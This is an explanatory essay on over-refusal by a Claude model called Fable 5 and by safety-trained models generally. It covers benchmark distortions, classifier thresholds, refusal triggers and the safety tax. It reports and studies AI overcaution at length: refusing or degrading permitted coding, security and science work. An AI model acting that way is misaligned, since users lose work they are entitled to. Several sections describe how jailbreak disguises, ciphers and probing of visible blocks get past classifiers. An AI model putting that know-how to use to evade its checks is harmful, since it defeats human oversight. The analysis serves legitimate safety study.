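Several independent groups tested Fable 5 before its suspension. The article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected their results. These results all predate the patch, and they don't separate the effects of standing policy from those of classifier mistakes.

Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, published two versions of its scores. Fable 5 got 75.14% on the overall Vals Index when refused prompts were retried on Opus 4.8, and 74.92% when refusals were counted as failures. The fallback model added only 0.22 points on this mix of tasks, so a typical user would hardly have noticed the safeguards.

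By contrast, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 fell from 93.18% with fallback to 55.56% without it, and from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 contributed the difference, so it must have correctly answered nearly 38% of the questions, and the classifiers must have diverted at least that many. Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused almost every question on biology and cybersecurity, which looks more like a deliberate ban on those subjects than a series of errors.

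Artificial Analysis combines ten tests into its Intelligence Index. Fable 5's score included answers from the fallback model, which handled about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Fable 5 still placed first with 64.9. Programmers can learn little from this result, because an average over so many subjects can hide a large loss in one type of work.

Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of long professional tasks from 55 fields. In the paper of the same name, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) report that Fable 5 passed 22.0% of tasks in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% in OpenAI's Codex and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% in Claude Code. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* adds that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. It gives a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted.

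These numbers are inconsistent. With 35% of tasks diverted, the formula gives 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%, one percentage point below the published 22.0%. A result of 22.0% would mean that only about 15% of tasks were diverted, and rounding cannot explain the difference.

The 35% is probably about right, and the 22.0% probably comes from a slightly different set of runs. The public version of the benchmark has 152 tasks. Both pass rates are possible only if Fable 5 handled 101 tasks alone, with 23 passes, and the other 51 (34%) were diverted, with 9 passes. The article's figure of 23.8% for GPT-5.5 on the tasks that weren't diverted also fits, since 24 out of 101 is 23.8%.

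On this reading, Fable 5 passed 32 of 152 tasks, or 21.1%. The published 22.0% corresponds to 33.5 passes, and the half pass would make sense if the testers averaged repeated runs of the same task, as Sun and colleagues did for some configurations. The extra 1.5 passes barely change the score, but they change the back-calculated share from 34% to 15% because the pass rates on the two groups of tasks are so close.

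The 5-point difference between those groups does not measure what users lost, because the groups contained different tasks. Many of the diverted tasks were scientific ones that the classifiers had labelled as cybersecurity or biology, and Fable 5 might have done worse on them even without the diversion. Measuring the loss would require running Mythos 5 on the same 51 tasks.

In June, the security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks and saw no safety refusals. Its benchmark tests whether a model writes safe code, which Anthropic's policy permits, while Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. Fable 5's score was still unremarkable, partly because it ran out of time more often than any other combination of model and coding tool that the company had tested. Someone who saw only the score might have wrongly blamed the safeguards. Repeating the test on the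 patched system would be a good way to check Moussouris's warning that the patch would hinder defenders.

In *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark in which a main model directs several helpers, Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 on 124 turns, nearly all in one scenario about analysing captured network traffic. Fable 5 completed only one of that scenario's six rounds. But the scenario had also triggered a software fault that made Opus 4.8 stall when it ran alone, and this fault caused at least part of Fable 5's low score.

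### When fewer refusals look like a better model

Refusals can also distort comparisons between a model and its successor. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the behaviour of simulated environments, including software. Fable 5 refused 80% of its items and Fable 5.1 refused 41%, nearly all on cybersecurity grounds. On the items they answered, the models scored 36.8% and 36.6% respectively. If refusals count as failures, the published rates imply scores of about 7% and 22%, an apparent threefold improvement that came mostly from the safeguards blocking fewer requests. The two models answered different sets of items, so their similar scores on those items don't prove that their abilities are equal.

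Even with the improved safeguards, Fable 5.1 refused items about code far more often than items about games. It refused 374 of the 526 items about code (71%) and 11 of the 334 items about games (3%).

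## Why does a filter tuned against jailbreaks stop harmless requests?

A programmer and an attacker can send a classifier much the same text, so no setting blocks every harmful request and allows every harmless one. To miss fewer harmful requests, a developer has to block more harmless ones. A new jailbreak worsens this trade-off unless the classifier improves. The problem is more noticeable in long coding sessions, because the classifier has hundreds of chances to make a mistake in each one.

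### Scores and thresholds

A classifier gives each request a score, which is higher the more harmful the request appears. The developer picks a threshold, and the system blocks every request that scores above it. In Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the classifier that checks requests is a language model. The researchers put the whole conversation into a template that ends with the unfinished sentence "The dialog was", and train the model to complete the sentence by saying whether the conversation was harmful. The score is the probability of the "harmful" continuation. Another classifier scores the answer as the main model writes it, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as that score passes a threshold.

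Suppose harmless requests score 20 on average and openly harmful ones score 69. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds fall within 10 points of the group's average. The curves overlap, so some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones. With a threshold of 46, the system catches 99% of openly harmful requests and flags 0.5% of harmless ones.

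Then someone finds a disguise that lowers a harmful request's score by 10 points. Disguised requests average 59, and the old threshold catches only 90% of them. If the classifier stays the same, the developer can catch more of them only by lowering the threshold.

| Threshold | Harmless requests flagged | Openly harmful requests caught | Disguised harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.5% | 98.9% | 90.3% |
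| 41 | 1.8% | 99.7% | 96.4% |
| 36 | 5.5% | over 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 31 | 13.6% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

To catch 99% again, the developer has to lower the threshold to 36, which flags almost twelve times as many harmless requests as before. Each further reduction catches fewer additional disguised requests and flags more additional harmless ones. Lowering the threshold from 46 to 41 catches six more of every 100 disguised requests and flags another 132 of every 10,000 harmless ones, while lowering it from 36 to 31 catches less than one more and flags another 809. These numbers are invented and real scores don't follow neat bell curves, but every classifier with overlapping curves has this kind of trade-off.

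The developer can also retrain the classifier to give disguised requests higher scores. This avoids blocking more harmless requests only if their scores stay low. That was unlikely for the Amazon technique, which used a plain request to fix some code as its disguise. Anthropic did retrain its classifier, but did not mention in its announcement whether it also lowered the threshold.

### The safety margin

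The safety margin is the range of scores between the threshold, where blocking starts, and the higher score at which a request is as likely to be harmful as harmless. The system blocks every request in this range, even though each one is probably harmless.

In the example, if one request in 10,000 is harmful, the upper point is at about 63. A developer who blocked only requests above 63 would almost never stop harmless work, but would miss 28% of even the openly harmful requests. With the threshold at 46, the margin runs from 46 to 63. A request at 46 has about one chance in 4,800 of being harmful, so blocking it makes sense only if missing a harmful request is at least 4,800 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That ratio is easy to defend for an attack on a power grid, but not for a known bug in a hobby project.

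Some blocked requests lie outside the margin, so narrowing it would not let them through. One example is a harmless request that the filter mistakenly scores at 70. Another is authorised attack testing on Fable 5, which Anthropic's policy forbids whatever the user's reasons.

After a bypass, a developer has good reason to widen the margin, because if attackers adopt the disguise, more of the requests just below the old threshold are harmful. A developer who still thinks a miss is 4,800 times as bad as a false positive should lower the threshold from 46 to about 41, which would catch 96% of the disguised requests. Lowering it to 36 would catch 99% again, but makes sense only if a miss is about 39,000 times as bad. When officials want a technique stopped almost completely, as they did in June 2026, they push the developer towards the higher ratio.

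A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. If a disguise takes 10 points off a request that would have scored 65, the request still scores 55 and is blocked by a threshold of 46. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unblocks only requests inside the margin, and at the end of June it classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. By that classification, the Amazon researchers had unblocked only work that was probably harmless, and the patch closed a gap in the margin. This fits the known bugs that Fable 5 found better than it fits the exploit demonstration, which Anthropic would class as high-risk.

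### Why most flags are false

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier flags 99% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it flags 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its flags are correct.

In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

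share of flags that are correct = ch / (ch + f(1 − h))

Raising c from 99% to 100% barely changes the result. For half the flags to be correct, f would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 harmless requests, a fiftieth of its value in the example.

Internet censorship filters have the same problem. *Censorship Resistance* (2014) points out that when a censor's error rate is as large as the share of traffic it is looking for, almost everything it blocks can be a false positive. Even the newer system in Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) flagged just 0.05% of real traffic, but if one request in 10,000 were harmful, at most one in five of those flags could be correct.

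The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true share of harmful requests is probably much higher among requests about exploits than among requests in general. A filter can be worth having even if most of its flags are false. The one in the example stops 99 of the 100 harmful requests and lets through 99.5% of the harmless ones. But a developer who took a single flag as a sign of bad intent would usually be mistaken, because most of the requests it blocks are harmless.

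### Long coding sessions

A coding agent, a model that works through a task on its own, may take hundreds of steps in one session as it opens files, edits them and runs tests. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, independent of the other steps. The chance that a 500-step session is interrupted at least once is then 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. That chance is 5% for 50 steps and 86% for 2,000. To keep it below 5% for 500 steps, the developer would have to cut false flags to about one step in 10,000.

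Real steps are not independent, because software that calls a model normally resends the earlier conversation with each request. An old exploit in a file that the agent opened at step 40 can therefore still cause a block at step 41. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or reword the turn that caused a refusal, or to clear the history, because the refusals will otherwise continue. Anthropic gives the same reason for keeping a flagged conversation on the fallback model: another attempt on the original "would predictably be declined again".

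Content that passed the filter earlier can also contribute to a later block. A list of open network ports at step 40 and a crash report at step 200 may each be unremarkable, but a classifier that checks them together could flag them as preparation for an attack. The chance of a false positive may therefore rise as a session goes on.

A filter can flag text that the user never typed. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of nearly every session (The Register, *It blocked us at 'hello'*). In one session he had typed only "hello!", and the agent had not opened any files. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), he concluded that the classifier was reacting to the fixed text that Claude Code sends before every conversation, such as its instructions and tool descriptions.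 If so, rewording his message could not have helped. This is only one user's diagnosis, but a fixed cause would explain why the flags recurred.

When false flags cluster, they affect fewer users but disrupt each one more. A thousand sessions of 500 steps contain 500,000 steps, so a false flag rate of 0.1% gives 500 flags. If the flags are independent, they interrupt about 390 of the sessions, mostly once each. If they come in runs of 50, they interrupt at most ten sessions, and each of those loses 50 steps. A filter can therefore have a low average false flag rate and still make the model nearly unusable for a few users. Clustering also makes repeated flags weaker evidence against a user than they appear. Ten flags in one conversation may all come from the same file, in which case they are little better evidence of the user's intentions than one flag would be.

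### How a classifier learns where to draw the line

Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers mostly on examples that language models had written. They started with a "constitution", a set of rules listing harmful and harmless kinds of content. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list covered making and spreading certain controlled chemicals, and the harmless list included the chemistry of cooking, batteries and soap.

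A model that had not been trained to refuse then wrote requests and answers for each kind of content. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the same content in different forms. They also added ordinary harmless requests written by contractors. A developer can respond to a new jailbreak by changing the rules and generating new examples, without first collecting thousands of real attacks.

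One of the rules against jailbreaks also covers harmless work. Attackers had used ciphers to hide forbidden answers from the classifier that checks the model's output, so the researchers trained the classifiers to block every attempt to teach the model a cipher, a new language or any other code, whatever the hidden message was. Someone who asks for help with a homemade text encoding, or who invents a language for a novel, could break this rule even if the request has nothing to do with chemistry. The classifier would be working as intended if it blocked the request, because the researchers made the rule broad as a safety margin.

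The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding set rates of extra refusals on three collections of prompts. The number of jailbreaks the system caught therefore depended on how many harmless requests its developers were willing to have it refuse. For ordinary conversations of several turns, they allowed refusals to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

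The paper describes three versions with very different refusal rates.

| Version | Subject of the rules | Effect on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Refused about 44% |
| Improved version | The same | False positives on about 1.74% |
| Final version | Chemical weapons only | Refused 0.38 percentage points more than the model alone |

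Of all the versions, the prototype withstood the longest attack by people. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak that got it to answer all ten test questions. But the researchers had put robustness first, and the prototype refused almost half of all conversations, which made it unusable as a product.

They cut the refusals by describing many more kinds of harmless content, resetting the thresholds and training on more varied examples. The harmless examples also improved the classifiers' robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. This fits the picture of two curves, because when harmless requests score lower, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more jailbreaks within the same limit on false positives.

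In automated tests, the final version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase small enough that it could have been chance. But the participants who failed to break the prototype never attacked the final version, so the paper does not show that one system had both the prototype's resistance and the low refusal rate. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a later public trial with eight questions about chemical weapons. For the first five days, no participant got detailed answers to all eight. Four of the 339 participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

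The small average increase also hid a high error rate in advanced chemistry. The final classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a broad exam for language models, but 26% of those in the much harder GPQA. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the classifiers did not understand the advanced material well enough, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. Something similar could happen with code. Developers keep costs down by using classifiers that are smaller than the model they guard, and these are most likely to misjudge the hardest harmless work.

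### Would a hidden safeguard block less?

A user who sees each block can learn which wordings get through. In June 2026 Anthropic gave this as its reason for hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards. The safeguard covered requests for help developing the most advanced language models, and enforced a standing ban on using Claude to build competing models.

The original system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, gave as examples the early stages of training, the systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective without telling the user, for instance by changing the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. The requests would not fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

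Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics felt a tool should either do what the user asks or refuse openly. Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within two days, so that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

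In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved. It argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and have very few false positives.

Visible blocks do help attackers. Suppose a user can make a disguise stronger or weaker by degrees, and each attempt ends in either an answer or a visible block. The user can halve the remaining range with each attempt, and so find the weakest disguise that works to within a thousandth of the original range in ten attempts. If the safeguard is hidden, the user has to work out after each attempt whether the answer is worse than it should be, which is slow and takes expertise. Mowshowitz accepts this part of the argument. He quotes a user who claimed that Fable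 5 would help with research on the inner workings of models if the user kept mentioning safety and never wrote "improve", though Mowshowitz suspects that such posts are mostly jokes.

A broader filter may not be the right response. An attacker who can test wordings freely will keep changing them until one scores just below the threshold, wherever the developer sets it. Lowering the threshold helps only if the stronger disguise needed to get past it leaves the attacker worse off. It often does, because disguises can confuse the model as well as the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA's hardest questions fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and to 49% with another.

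A developer can also make probing expensive. By September 2026 Anthropic was charging for some requests that its classifiers refused, including those about AI development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Users whose harmless requests are refused by mistake can be charged too. Anthropic applied the charge to the subjects where it measured the fewest false positives. These included AI development, whose safeguard had become visible three months earlier, so a visible filter on this subject evidently did not have to stay very broad. But Anthropic published no rates, and the number of false positives may be low partly because few people do this kind of work.

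Anthropic's argument also leaves out how a hidden safeguard affects users' trust. Mowshowitz points out that people would suspect sabotage whenever Fable 5 gave an odd answer about machine learning. He would rather see ten times as many visible blocks than have a large share of users worrying about hidden ones. He also notes that every AI company's training limits some answers in ways users cannot see. Anthropic's plan differed in that it would deliberately weaken particular answers and present them as Fable 5's normal work.

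A programmer who gets poor advice from Fable 5 about a training program can't tell whether the fault lies in the program, the model or a hidden safeguard, and might spend hours looking for a bug that isn't there. With a visible fallback, the programmer at least knows to rephrase the request or try another model. Users also can't report mistaken interventions they don't notice, so Anthropic would have had less chance to find and correct them. Outside testers would have had trouble too, because many of the comparisons in the previous section depend on knowing which model produced each answer.

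## Why does training a model to resist jailbreaks make it refuse harmless requests?

In safety training, developers show a model harmful requests paired with refusals until it refuses such requests without help from a classifier. The harmful requests also contain harmless words and phrases, and the model can learn to refuse harmless requests that contain them. Safety instructions in the prompt can have a similar effect. Most of the extra refusals are of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and ordinary coding tests contain few such requests.

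### How a model learns the wrong cue

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training ties the refusal to the whole request, including ordinary phrases such as "can you help me" and "create a video". The paper calls these harmless phrases refusal triggers.

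To test the idea, they had another model remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally. They then trained a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything, using the objective

L = αL₁ + (1 − α)L₂

Here L₁ is the model's error on harmful requests, which it should refuse, and L₂ is its error on ordinary requests, which it should answer. Training reduces L, so a larger α puts more weight on refusing.

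Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful requests alone (α = 1), it refused every cleaned-up request. With 80% of the training weight on ordinary requests (α = 0.2), it still refused 71%. The refusal rate fell to 45% for looser rewordings that left out several of the original details, so refusals depended partly on how closely a request resembled the training examples.

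*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces the same effect during training. Each training step on a harmful request also changes the model's answers to other requests, and the change is larger for requests that the model processes in a similar way. The model processed harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes very similarly throughout training. Even for normal prompts, the probability of refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle phases.

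The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained several small models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the answers to the harmful ones. In one version, each answer began with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" and then gave a reason, while in another it gave only the reason. After training on the stock phrases, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. It answered 39% of a set of harmless questions that contained alarming words, while the version trained on reasons alone answered 71%. The difference in safety was small: both versions answered 2% of the harmful requests in one test, and they answered 2% and 6% in another.

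If a model's training answers to harmful requests all start with a stock phrase, it can easily learn to produce that phrase in response to any cue that often appears in those requests, even a single word. Kim and Kim checked by hand which parts of 79 harmless questions had most influenced the first word of the answer. In the model trained on stock phrases, the most influential part was a risky-looking word in 61% of cases and an uninformative word in another 30%. In the model trained on reasons alone, it was a meaningful part of the question in 99% of cases.

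Training a model on a stock phrase can make it answer fewer harmless questions even if the phrase isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the share of harmless questions answered fell from 71% to 44%. Repeating a fixed opening therefore seems to cause much of the damage.

Kim and Kim also tested single words, including "kill", which programmers use to mean stopping a running program. For each word, they added the stock refusal only to training answers where the request contained that word, then asked the model 50 harmless questions containing it. The model answered 76% of the "kill" questions, compared with 82% when no training answer had a stock refusal. The difference is only three questions, but the share also fell for the other four words, including from 88% to 72% for "shoot" and from 64% to 52% for "steal".

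Xue and colleagues point to "inject", "drop" and "execute" as words in database programming that can sound alarming. A DROP command deletes a table, which is routine work. After safety training that included many ordinary instructions, their Llama model refused 99% of a set of harmless database questions. But it also refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, which hardly ever contain alarming words, so vocabulary cannot fully explain the refusals. This model had learned to refuse almost everything, and no company would release it. Commercial developers use far more varied training data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless requests, so stronger training does not have to make over-refusal worse.

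### Refusal inside the model

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and researchers can compare the lists for requests it refuses with those for requests it answers. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises the main findings. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests largely depend on one pattern in these numbers, called a direction, which is stronger when the model refuses. Artificially strengthening this pattern makes the model refuse harmless requests too. Later researchers found that a family of related directions can control refusal.

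Another study in that summary found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A successful jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Presumably, a model can also refuse a request that it represents as harmless.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, asked whether mistaken refusals use the same direction as correct ones. They gave Llama-3.1-8B legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as analysing the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?", where the user wants the sentence classified rather than answered. A programmer who asks a model to sort log entries containing an attacker's commands is making a similar request.

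The directions for correct and mistaken refusals overlapped only partly, with a cosine similarity of 0.41, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Correct refusals shared nearly the same direction across tasks, while the direction of mistaken refusals varied by task. Wrongly refused requests, such as translations, stayed close to answered requests of the same kind.

The overlap helps explain why general pressure to refuse also affects harmless work. Training that strengthens the shared direction can push some harmless requests into refusal. The findings also suggest that correcting mistaken refusals in translation may do little to correct those in debugging. But the evidence comes from one small model and a handful of language tasks, and none of the main tasks involved writing code.

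### XSTest and OR-Bench

Researchers measure over-refusal with collections of harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest, from 2024, pairs safe questions with unsafe ones in similar wording. A safe programming question of this type is how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The larger OR-Bench has 80,000 machine-written prompts in ten categories that models often refuse. It also includes a subset of harder prompts and a separate set of toxic ones, so that a model cannot do well by answering everything.

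In *LLM Improvement for Jailbreak Defense*, a 2024 workshop paper, Panda, Nizar and Wick noted that researchers working on jailbreak defences had mostly tried to lower the attack success rate without checking for over-refusal. When Panda and colleagues tested prominent defences for it, they found "alarmingly high" rates.

Xue and colleagues' results show how much the choice of test matters. They trained the same Llama model in two ways: supervised training, where the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning, where it writes its own answers and a fixed rule rewards the safe ones.

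| Requests | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths, refused | 0% | 95.8% | 0% |
| Database questions, refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 2.1% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Harmful requests, answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.2% |

After reinforcement learning, the model scores almost as well as before on the maths and database tests, but it refuses nearly every hard OR-Bench prompt. A developer who ran only the first two tests would have missed the refusals. The OR-Bench figure overstates how often a typical user would be refused, because the subset contains only prompts that are difficult to judge. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they would have missed evasive answers.

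### Why coding tests miss the cost

Developers can also try to make a model more cautious by adding instructions to the prompt. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) tested two such defences on diffusion language models. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes. Self-Reminder adds a safety reminder to the user's request, and RPO adds a fixed piece of text optimised to resist jailbreaks. The table gives the results for the model LLaDA-8B.

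| Defence | Average refusals on reasoning, maths and coding tests | Refusals on XSTest | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.22% | 63.29% |
| Self-Reminder | 0.93% | 20.56% | 28.41% |
| RPO | 0.19% | 28.33% | 43.46% |

Self-Reminder and RPO both kept average refusals on the ordinary tests below 1%, but Self-Reminder raised refusals on XSTest by 8.34 percentage points and RPO raised them by 16.11. In a sample of 180 questions, that is about 15 and 29 more refusals. RPO looked better than Self-Reminder on the ordinary tests because it caused fewer refusals there, but it raised refusals on XSTest about twice as much and stopped fewer attacks.

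Neither defence made LLaDA-8B refuse any of the problems sampled from MBPP, the coding test, which asks for short Python functions. A typical problem might ask for the largest number in a list, which doesn't resemble an attack. If a share s of a test's questions resemble those in XSTest, and a defence raises refusals on such questions by d points, refusals on the whole test rise by about s × d points. If one coding problem in 100 resembled XSTest's questions, RPO's increase of 16 points would add only 0.16 points overall, or less than one refusal in 180 problems. If half of a security engineer's questions did, the same defence would add 8 points.

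A small sample can also miss a moderate refusal rate. If a model refused 1.7% of coding problems, a sample of 180 would still contain no refusals about one time in 20.

Results varied between models. On Dream-7B, another diffusion model, RPO raised refusals on XSTest from 28% to 58% and caused refusals on 11.7% of the coding problems. Self-Reminder barely changed Dream's XSTest refusals. An ordinary coding test can therefore reveal severe over-refusal, but a good result is weak evidence that a defence does not affect security-related programming.

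### Rules written after an attack

After a jailbreak succeeds, a developer has a record of what went wrong and wants a rule that would have stopped it. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of writing such rules for coding agents. In both, a language model wrote up to 10,000 characters of security rules, which were added to the system prompt.

For "proactive" rules, the language model read a list of known attacks and noted concrete signs of each, such as a particular command or the path of a protected file. For "reactive" rules, it read records of attacks that had succeeded against an unprotected agent and identified why they had worked. A reactive rule might treat a claim of administrator authorisation as attempted manipulation.

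Wu and colleagues then gave six models descriptions of 731 harmless software tasks and counted refusals on safety grounds. With proactive rules, the models refused between 0.11% and 0.14% on average, and never more than 0.68%. Reactive rules also caused few refusals in most cases, but they produced all four results above 0.68%. In the worst case, Qwen3-Coder-Next refused 16.3% of the tasks (about 119). With proactive rules against the same group of attacks, it refused 0.27% (two tasks).

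Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary tasks rarely contain the specific commands that proactive rules name. Reactive rules describe broader signs of bad intent, which can also appear in harmless tasks. For example, many real administrators ask for help with their own systems.

Any patch for a jailbreak involves the same choice between a narrow rule against the reported wording, which is easy to get around by rephrasing, and a broad rule, which covers more variations but also more ordinary work. Anthropic faced the same problem of generalising from a failure with the Fable 5 patch. That patch was a classifier and not a list of instructions, so the figures from *SKILLSHIELD* cannot be used to predict its error rate.

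A patch written after an attack doesn't have to be broad, though. The proactive rules also came from known attacks, but for those rules the language model took a concrete sign from each attack instead of a general lesson.

Reactive rules gave some extra protection over proactive ones. Without any rules, attacks succeeded 67.4% of the time. When each set of rules covered a group of related attacks, the rate fell to 36.2% with proactive rules and 35.4% with reactive ones. The difference was less than one percentage point, while average refusals of harmless tasks rose from under 0.15% with proactive rules to 1.49% with reactive ones. For the group of attacks behind the 16.3% figure, reactive rules made a larger difference, lowering the success rate across the six models from 58.4% to 52.1%. When each set covered only one type of attack, the rate was 14.5% with proactive rules and 10.1% with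 reactive ones.

The test on harmless tasks may have missed failures other than refusals, because Wu and colleagues gave the models only the task descriptions and did not check whether agents could finish the work. Under one set of reactive rules, GPT-oss-120B hardly ever refused a harmful task, yet 92.5% of its attempts at those tasks failed. If the rules caused those failures, they might also make agents fail at harmless tasks without refusing.

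### Defensive security with and without refusals

*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines how refusal behaviour hinders defenders by comparing Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models with versions whose refusal behaviour other people had removed. The models ran without outside classifiers, so the differences come from the models themselves.

In the most practical test, the two Gemma versions had to repair 59 known security flaws in Java programs. Li and colleagues kept the code the same but worded each task in three ways. One used plain code-review language, another added that the user had permission to inspect the code, and the third used professional security terms such as "exploitability". The table combines the last two wordings. Each repair had to pass every stage in turn.

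| Stage reached | Plain wording (59 tasks): refusals intact | Plain wording: refusals removed | Permission or security wording (118 tasks): refusals intact | Permission or security wording: refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable repair | 32 | 40 | 21 | 80 |
| Could be applied to the code | 29 | 38 | 15 | 77 |
| Program compiled | 11 | 19 | 5 | 39 |
| Known attack blocked | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
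| All tests passed | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The version without refusals gave a usable repair in 68% of tasks under either kind of wording, while the intact version fell from 54% to 18% from one wording to the other. Telling the intact version that the user had permission reduced usable repairs from 32 to 13, and security terms reduced them further, to 8. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to refuse in response to certain words, because a statement of permission suggests that the task might need permission.

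The count of unusable answers includes answers in the wrong format as well as refusals, and the version without refusals still failed to give a usable repair in almost a third of tasks. But wording alone caused the intact model's 36-point drop.

With plain wording, refusal behaviour did no clear harm by the final stage. The intact Gemma completed 2 Java repairs and the other version completed 1. Li and colleagues also tried plain wording on flaws in Python programs, where the intact model completed 6 repairs and the other 5, and in C and C++ programs, where the counts were 7 and 4. These numbers are too small to show that the intact model was better, and in Java it produced fewer repairs that compiled.

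Both versions nearly always answered tasks that only required analysis, but wording could still affect the quality of their answers. The intact Gemma's accuracy at naming the type of flaw in a piece of code fell from 23% with plain wording to about 17% with either of the other wordings. The version without refusals scored between 18% and 19% with all three wordings. The intact Qwen model's accuracy didn't drop in this way, so the effect may be specific to Gemma. Both models were slightly better at finding the exact faulty line once their refusals were removed, but they still seldom found it. Qwen's first guess was right 7% of the time, up from 4%.

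Removing refusals can also change a model's other abilities, which weakens the comparison. The comparison also measures the effect of all the model's refusal behaviour, not just the part a developer added against jailbreaks. A defender can try to avoid refusals by describing the task in plain terms, but an attacker can do the same, which limits how much protection a refusal based on wording can give.

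### Does safety training make a model less accurate?

A model could also become worse at the tasks it still accepts. Researchers call this the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models through the change

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the weights before safety training, θ for the weights afterwards, and J for performance on reasoning tests. If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop.

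*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) counts losses in code completion as part of the safety tax and calls it inevitable. It cites an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. However, the details of the training matter. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and general ability.

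Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that most of the loss of accuracy was avoidable. They trained three reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on harmful requests paired with refusals. When training could change every weight, the models became much safer but less accurate. The researchers suspected that this training made many changes that refusing did not require, which disturbed the weights used for reasoning.

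They therefore tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small correction. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix W that training adjusts, the new version is

W′ = W + cBA

where c is a constant. In the smallest version, B is a single column of numbers and A is a single row. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full training can change about 16.8 million numbers independently, while the correction depends on only 8,192.

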